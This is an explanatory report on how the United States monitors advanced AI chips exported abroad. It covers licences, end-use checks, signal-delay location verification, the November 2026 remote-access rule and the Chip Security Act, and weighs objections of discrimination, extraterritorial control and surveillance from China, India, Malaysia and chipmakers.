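# Objections to US monitoring of AI chips abroad as discrimination, extraterritorial control and surveillance

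## What the United States monitors and what its critics object to

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and increasingly checks where those chips are abroad and who owns or rents them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls civilian goods with military uses, writes and enforces most of the rules. The rules mainly target China, but they also bind firms in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil because chips pass through several companies and countries before they are used. China rejects the whole system. Indian critics liken it to the unequal bargain over nuclear weapons, Southeast Asian governments accept some parts and refuse others, and American chipmakers have other complaints.

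### Chips, compute and licences

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve, and training the largest models takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The computing power the chips supply is called compute, and it can be counted in chips or in the operations they can perform.

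Chips are easier to control than software because someone has to make, ship, house and power them, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can duplicate it and send it abroad in minutes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions in AI policy, gives four reasons for governing AI through compute: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to quantify, and their supply chain is concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rated supply concentration as high for compute, medium for algorithms and low for data. By its figures, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip most AI models run on). Making the most advanced chips depended on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and on machines that only the Dutch company ASML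 builds.

None of this is guaranteed to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs. Other countries may also learn to make their own chips. Some chips already go uncounted, and by one estimate smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says such estimates are very uncertain because they build on detected cases, and the hidden share could be 50% or 90%. For the same number of detected chips, a hidden share of 90% implies a total five times as large as a hidden share of 50%.

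American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, Feldgoise notes, but factories outside the United States make them. US law reaches them all the same. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS cites as its authority in the Federal Register (2026), covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a single foreign country. A further provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. For advanced chips it applies to every destination in the world, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A processor that Nvidia designs in California, TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells in Malaysia may therefore need an American licence without ever having been in America.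 (American investigators have a harder time getting there, which is one reason smuggling works.)

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular user for a particular use. BIS can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. In January 2026 it dropped its presumption of refusal for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to judge applications case by case. To get a licence, the exporter must show that the buyer screens its own customers, arrange for an American laboratory to test samples, and list any remote users with ties to eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The application therefore gives BIS information it would otherwise have to find out for itself.

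Remote users matter because a company can use a data centre's chips over a network without possessing them. From 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by requiring a licence when a data centre anywhere supplies significant compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

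Morrison Foerster describe the growth of these controls as a long trend that advanced "in fits and starts". The main steps were these:

- **October 2022:** BIS begins a series of controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, aimed at China.
- **October 2024:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) creates a faster route for pre-approved data centres abroad.
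- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorts countries into tiers.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 to China.
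- **March 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes its version of the Chip Security Act.
- **November 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Denial, monitoring and verification

The debate tends to run together three activities that differ in who agrees to them and who sees the results.

Denial means withholding chips, or selling fewer or weaker ones. It happens before the sale and needs nobody's consent abroad. The November 2026 rule is mostly denial: BIS says in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

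Once a chip has left the seller, the United States monitors for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an item is where its licence says. The Chip Security Act would go further. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the committee's text as letting the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits and signals that show roughly where a chip is. The bill is not yet law, but it is one of several chip measures that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the news that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed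 a slate of these measures. A buyer accepts monitoring as a condition of getting the chips, but the buyer's government may have had no say.

Arms-control specialists use "verification" to mean checks on an agreement in which two or more states promise to limit themselves. Each state accepts the checks so that the others can trust its promise. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses inspectors, cameras and accounting records to confirm that the material stays in peaceful use. No agreement of this kind covers AI chips.

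The same monitoring tool can serve politically very different purposes, which makes them easy to confuse. A signal confirming that a chip is in Malaysia could help the United States enforce a ban on sales to China, or help the United States and China check a treaty that limits them equally. Critics sometimes blame monitoring for harm caused by the denial of chips, and would still be angry about being denied chips if all inspections stopped. Defenders sometimes claim that monitoring is as legitimate as nuclear inspections, but those rest on agreements that the inspected states signed.

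### Three objections and one data centre

Critics say the United States treats others unequally by deciding which countries and companies may have powerful chips and imposing checks that it does not accept for itself. They also object that it uses US law to control what companies in other countries do on their own soil with equipment they already own. Their third objection is that information collected to catch smugglers could also reveal to Washington what foreign companies and governments are doing with their computers.

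The objections about discrimination, extraterritorial control and surveillance are often raised together, but any of them can be valid without the others. A hypothetical example is a Malaysian company with 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia that is not American-owned wants to buy 1,000 more chips. Under the November rule it needs a licence, because BIS counts Malaysia among five countries with a high risk of diversion. An American-owned data centre across the road can buy the same chips without a licence, as long as the seller files certain reports. If the chips leave from a warehouse in Texas and BIS asks nothing further after they arrive, the United States is controlling goods at its own border and learning very little. The remaining complaint is that two neighbours in the same business are treated differently because of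 where their parent companies are based.

If the company instead rents 1,000 of its existing chips to a Chinese firm that wants to train a language model, the deal needs an American licence, even though no chip moves and the deal is legal in Malaysia. The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Morrison Foerster point out that the requirement applies even when the operator had no part in the original export. The deal raises only the objection that US law reaches into a contract between two foreign companies. Malaysia cannot complain that BIS has singled it out as a host, because a data centre in Norway would face the same rule, and BIS need never look inside the building.

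The intelligence objection would remain even if Malaysia and the United States signed a treaty under which AI chips in both countries reported their location, which would settle the objections about inequality and foreign law. If a US agency could read the server that received the reports, it could see over a year when a Malaysian company expanded and how fast. A list of customers would show for whom. How much this matters depends on the design. One proposed method times how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. It gives only a rough location and doesn't expose the data on the chip, according to the AI news outlet Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Customer lists probably reveal more than the location reports, and BIS already asks for some.

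*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. If the report is correct, Alibaba could use the chips without anyone having to bring them into China.

### Who objects to what

China makes all three objections. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its remote-access rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual phrase for US law applied abroad. The spokesperson also accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, which is a complaint about being denied technology. Chinese authorities had raised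 the concern about intelligence gathering in 2025, when they questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The company replied that the chips contained no "kill switches" or hidden access. China is the main target of the controls and would have reason to oppose them however Washington enforced them, so its opposition is weak evidence that the monitoring is the problem, though its arguments may still be right.

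Indian officials and analysts are most associated with the objection to unequal treatment. Indian governments have long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which India never signed. They call it discriminatory because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids the weapons to its other parties. Indians use the term "technology denial" for withholding technology to keep other countries behind. The November 2026 rule does not include India among its five high-risk countries, so the grievance has more to do with India's rank in the American system, and with the AI Diffusion Rule that would have limited its purchases, than with any current inspection.

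Governments in Southeast Asia object mainly to US rules reaching into their countries. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and Mustaffa (2026) writes in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that projects counting on demand from Chinese firms are now at risk. The Malaysian government has largely cooperated. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply, but said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and that "we cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted US conditions on what American companies make in Malaysia, but refused any that would keep Chinese or other foreign firms from investing there (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was describing terms still under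 negotiation, which go beyond the published rule.

Johari has also asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. He says Malaysia can hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). This complicates the intelligence objection, because the minister assumes that the United States knows more than his own officials do about who holds the chips in Malaysia, and he wants Washington to share that information.

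American chipmakers, by contrast, object because they want to keep selling. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that tracking will make foreign customers trust it less and so reduce its market share. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster's word is the only evidence for this, since he says the company put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, an industry that loses sales if tracking goes ahead is a poor judge of whether tracking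 can work, so its claim that tracking may be infeasible needs support from someone with less at stake.

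## How US monitoring of chips abroad works

As of December 2026, no US statute requires location tracking of chips, although it gets most of the attention. To learn where chips are, BIS relies mainly on documents that companies fill in, and occasionally on officials who check in person. Congress and BIS keep adding to these methods because chips have kept reaching China despite them.

### Licence applications and customer checks

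An exporter that needs a licence tells BIS which chips it wants to send, how many, to whom and for what purpose. BIS shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS refuses the licence if the answers are unconvincing. An exporter that gives false answers risks fines and a ban on exporting, and a person who lied deliberately can go to prison.

Exporters often know little about their buyers, so BIS requires them to run "know your customer" checks, similar to those that banks run on people opening accounts. For H200 sales to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the Chinese buyer to run such checks too. The licence holder must also document downstream users and restrict resale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute doubts that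 this will work inside China, where chips can move after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and commercial and military users are hard to tell apart.

The checks also have to cover the buyer's owners. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a licence requirement dating from 2023 still covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement therefore applies when a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary orders chips. BIS also said that data centres that may have received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice, so a failed check doesn't always have consequences.

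Most information from these checks stays in company files. Companies must keep the records for five years, and BIS sees them when a company applies for a licence or an investigator asks for them. BIS therefore depends on firms that earn money from the sales they check. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charge is true, a founder of the seller was evading the checks that the company should have run.

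### Visits and random samples

An end-use check can reveal problems that don't appear in the documents. Before BIS grants a licence, an official may visit the buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the chips. After delivery, an official may count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the shipping papers. BIS posts export control officers at some US embassies and consulates to do this work and report their findings to Washington.

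BIS can put a buyer on its Unverified List if it cannot confirm that the buyer is genuine. The buyer then loses access to licence exemptions, and suppliers become wary of it. If a buyer is on the stricter Entity List, suppliers need a licence to sell it goods under US control, and BIS usually refuses. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, a company can also be put on the Unverified List if its government delays a requested check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days of delay. American officials have no right to enter a building in Malaysia or China, so they rely on the threat of a listing to gain access.

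BIS has very few people to send. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That territory includes Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries BIS now considers high-risk.

One proposal would let a small staff check more chips by having owners bring them in. BIS would pick chips at random from its records and tell their owners to take them to the nearest US embassy. An owner that had sold its chips to a smuggler couldn't produce the ones BIS picked.

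Sampling works well when a lot of chips are missing. Suppose a company is recorded as owning 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 5% of them. If BIS calls in 60 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are gone, the chance falls to 45%, and BIS would have to call in about 300 chips to raise it to 95% again. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so the method takes less work per chip as data centres grow. It is still a nuisance for honest owners, who have to shut down a server and take it apart each time. It also tests only whether the owner still has the chips, so a company that rented all 10,000 to a Chinese laboratory would pass every time.

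### Data centres approved in advance

A large data centre may buy thousands of chips in many shipments, and getting a separate licence for each shipment is slow. An authorisation BIS created in October 2024 lets suppliers ship to an approved data centre under one general permission. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government must assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure".

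In exchange, the data centre gives up more information than an ordinary buyer. Under the 2024 rule, BIS and other departments review its owners, customers and security before approving it. The operator then keeps a log of its chip inventory, reports to BIS twice a year and accepts site reviews. If it breaks the terms, BIS can withdraw the authorisation, and the operator must again apply for individual licences from an agency that has reason to distrust it. The authorisation is the most intrusive instrument BIS has set up so far, but companies choose to apply for it, and the host government has to take part. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide system that it never enforced, would have revised the authorisation.

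The Gulf chip deals involve a similar bargain, though the public knows less about the terms. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. In its announcement, the department didn't specify what the companies must report or how often. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Gulf buyers won approval by accepting closer inspection than a data centre in Malaysia would, or through better access to the White House.

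### Locating a chip by signal delay

The monitoring described so far depends on people, and location verification is meant to reduce that dependence. In the method that has attracted the most interest, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the response took.

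Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. The chip is usually a good deal closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

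With a server in Singapore, the arithmetic gives the following limits:

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, southern Johor or the nearest Indonesian islands |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Anywhere in Peninsular Malaysia, or as far away as Jakarta, but not China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Any of these places, or Shenzhen |

A fast response is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near the server that contacted it, but a slow response is only weak evidence that the chip is far away. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Johor on a congested network.

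The precision the method needs depends on how far the server is from the border. With a server in Singapore, 10 milliseconds is good enough to rule out China, but with one in Hanoi it isn't, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away and Guangzhou is about 800 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area, because the chip has to be within the distance limit for each one.

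The delay does not reveal the chip's workload, meaning what it is computing. A chip in Johor responds in the same way whether it is training a model for a Malaysian bank or for Alibaba. The method also doesn't help much with H200s that BIS has licensed for China, because BIS already knows which country they are in and worries about who is using them.

The method needs trusted servers close enough to the chips, keys that nobody can copy, and chips that are online. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken down or be in a warehouse, so someone has to go and find out. The chipmaker, BIS or an independent company could run the servers, and whoever does gets the timings first.

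### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November, as President Trump began a trip to China to meet Xi Jinping, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect three days later. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

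The first part of the rule requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's TPP as its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16), and about 760 H100s reach the limit. The limit is on total computing power, so it takes fewer of the newer, more powerful chips to reach it. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

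Operators can't avoid the limit just by spreading a customer across several buildings. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes it as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, BIS's older position on rented computing power. BIS can require a licence for the Johor company's rental deal because US export law treats a change in the use or user of an item, here the chip, within one foreign country as a "transfer". The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let BIS regulate remote access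 directly, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says, they "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case.

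The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exception applies only if the customer uses the computing exclusively for that purpose and the necessary reports go to the US government. For a customer to rely on the exception, someone has to establish what the chips are used for, so the rule covers these customers' workloads as well as who may rent a chip.

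The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add countries. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if they file reports, which are monthly, according to Stan. They are therefore still monitored, and BIS may well hear about their purchases more regularly than about those of a local company that applies for a licence once a year. The exemption covers only this second part, so an American-owned data centre in Johor still needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm.

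BIS presumes that the most advanced processors made in foreign factories are restricted AI chips unless the designer or manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule also reduces the ways that designers in countries facing a licence requirement can do so.

The penalty for a failed check normally falls on a company, but the November rule also threatens governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the export control system. It may also add the foreign companies and individuals involved to the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary sets no test for distinguishing a government that tolerates evasion from one that fails to notice it. Malaysia, for instance, has required permits for exports and re-exports of American AI chips since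 July 2025, but still had to open an inquiry into where Speedmatrix's chips went.

### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to, or move within, any foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

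Newsroom America lists the Commerce Department's options as inspections of facilities, signed statements from companies and location signals from the chips, and calls the signals the toughest. If the department required only signed statements, the Act would add little to existing customer checks, whereas signals would require exporters to be able to locate each covered chip they sold abroad, including in allied countries. The unanimous committee vote is therefore little guide to how much tracking the Act would produce.

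The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, chips could leave without any mechanism until the end of 2027. Even then, the requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that were feasible when the bill became law.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can rearrange its equipment beforehand. The point is sound, and it also applies to sampling, since the 95% figure above holds only if the owner can't guess which chips BIS will pick. Rehman also complains that the committee's deadlines are longer than those in the May 2025 version. That version would have required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they received credible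 information that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be or had been tampered with.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senators have considered adding three chip-security bills, including this one. In Political Wire's account of the Senate Banking chairman's endorsement, the chairman named none of the three. Negotiators expect to finish the defence bill's text in December.

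### Wider schemes that Washington dropped

The November rule singles out certain customers and countries. American officials have several times drafted something broader and then given it up.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted the accounts of troublesome customers. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for this reporting and set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

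That threshold was far higher than the one BIS uses now. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The 2024 proposal targeted a few very large training runs and would have given the government information about what foreign customers were doing. The 2026 rule covers much smaller customers, but only those with ties to particular countries, and it mainly requires information about who they are.

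After abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration drafted its own global licensing system, then withdrew it in March 2026. Its return to global licensing suggests that officials know smugglers can get around a list of five countries by moving to another country. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but that addresses the problem more slowly than global licensing would.

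### The American case for more checks

Supporters of monitoring point first to the scale of the smuggling. If the estimate of more than 450,000 chips in two years is right, and each chip was as powerful as an H100, smugglers delivered nearly 600 times the computing power at which a data centre now needs a licence. The estimate is very uncertain, as Feldgoise warned, but even if it were ten times too high, smuggling on that scale would still be a serious failure of the controls.

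*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, made deals for AI chips worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved these suspicions in court. Sales records can do little to settle the dispute, which is about where the chips went after Nvidia sold them. Counting the chips on site would be the most direct way to find out, but BIS has hardly anyone to do it. This shortage is the best argument for automatic location checks, which could cover thousands of chips a day, so that officers would only need to visit the ones that fail.

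Location checks, however, would not detect Chinese companies that rent chips legally in other countries. For that, BIS depends on what data centres find out about their customers. A smuggler who can no longer obtain chips may also rent them instead. A government that wants to keep computing power from China therefore needs to know both where chips are and who is using them, which is why monitoring has spread from the chips to the customers and, in the case of recommender systems, to what the chips are used for.

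Supporters also present monitoring as a condition of selling chips at all. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast argued that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. On this view, better checks should lead to more exports, since BIS could approve sales that it would otherwise have to refuse. Some foreign buyers would probably accept monitoring on those terms. But Mast also said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race", which is a reason to keep chips even from Chinese companies that never work for the military. A Chinese buyer therefore has little reason to think that a clean inspection record would get it more chips.

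## The objection that the rules treat countries unequally

Critics who call the chip rules discriminatory make three claims that are easy to confuse. They say the US government treats similar countries differently, that it exempts itself and American companies from what it demands of others, and that it wants to keep other countries behind. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

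To show unequal treatment, a critic has to find two countries that pose about the same risk but face different rules. Whether the US exempts itself is easier to check, because anyone can read in the rules whether the duties apply inside the US and to companies with American parents. The purpose of the rules is the hardest to establish, because officials usually give several reasons at once, and a rule written to stop smuggling can hold a country back as a side effect. Officials' statements are some evidence of purpose, as are restrictions that would be pointless if smuggling were the only worry.

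### The tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule is the best case for studying unequal treatment because it ranked every country. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so no country was ever subject to it.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the favoured countries by name. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in the middle tier.

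| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | The United States and 18 others: Canada; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; Australia and New Zealand; and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland | No national cap |
| Middle | About 150 others, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap for each country, with ways to get more |
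| Bottom | About two dozen, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | BIS presumes refusal |

The middle-tier cap was 790 million units of TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally have approved applications until a country reached its cap and refused them afterwards. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government that brought its export controls and technology security into line with America's could double its cap. A company that met strict security standards could buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times its country's standard cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

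Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, equates the total computing power of 50,000 H100s with that of about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. A capped country's share of the world's computing power would have shrunk, because companies in the top tier could keep buying without limit.

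The strongest evidence of unequal treatment is the list of countries in the middle tier. It included Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members and reliable supporters of American security policy, as well as Portugal and Greece. India and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen. CSIS suggests that Washington applied an unstated criterion, that partners' export controls and enforcement should closely match its own. That would be defensible, since weak enforcement makes smuggling easier. But only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and a lorry can drive from Germany, which was in it, to Poland, which was not, without stopping at customs. It is hard to see why BIS would consider chips safe in Germany if it thought they were at risk in Poland.

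The rule also set different reporting requirements for different tiers. A company selling to a top-tier buyer had to send BIS the buyer's signed assurances only if the buyer's total reached 253 million units of TPP, about 16,000 H100s. A company using the exemption for small orders to supply a middle-tier buyer had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s. The rule also took account of a company's nationality when it operated abroad, so an Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt would not have had the same free access to chips as a German company's.

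The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the result "a new, two-tiered world order" and predicted that it would backfire. But not every middle-tier country stood to lose. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

BIS gave commercial and diplomatic reasons for withdrawing the rule in its notice, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". This is probably the closest the US government has come to accepting the complaint, but BIS treated the downgrading as a problem for American diplomacy and did not concede that the ranking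 was unfair. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, as Morrison Foerster point out.

### Five countries and an American exemption

The November 2026 rule has no tiers or national caps. It adds the five countries that BIS considers high-risk (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) to the places where advanced chips need a licence. It also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

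The evidence of diversion is fairly good for three of the five countries: Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports allegations that Singapore-based Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Indonesian officials who raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary found unused server racks with the processors missing. Malaysia is looking into Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor, and is checking with customs whether chips have left the country. None of these cases involves Thailand or Brazil, for which the public evidence seems much thinner.

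The exemption for American-owned buyers is harder to defend on grounds of risk. Its best justification is that American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one, so the threat of punishment is more credible. Sellers also have to report these purchases. But ownership is a poor guide to who smuggles. The Super Micro co-founder indicted in March 2026 worked for an American company. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule, which created new licence requirements for foreign buyers but exempted American-owned ones, as the first policy response to a scandal involving the former chief executive of Nvidia, also an American company.

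The November rule is more one-sided than the rule it replaced because its licence exemption covers only American companies. The January 2025 rule put allies in the top tier, so German, Japanese and South Korean companies shared the privileges of American ones. Now a German-owned data centre in Johor needs a licence and an American-owned one does not, although nobody has accused Germany's data centres of wrongdoing.

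### What the five governments said

Malaysia came closest to protesting, though it took a few weeks. On 18 November, two days after the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Washington had not yet officially communicated its requirements, and the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it did, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported. By 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was voicing concerns and refusing to turn away investors from other countries, though he also stressed the role of American companies in Malaysia's chip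 industry, The Straits Times reported. On 6 December he called the matter quite worrying but under control, and had two ministers assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

Singapore responded by trying to reassure Washington. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Two ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

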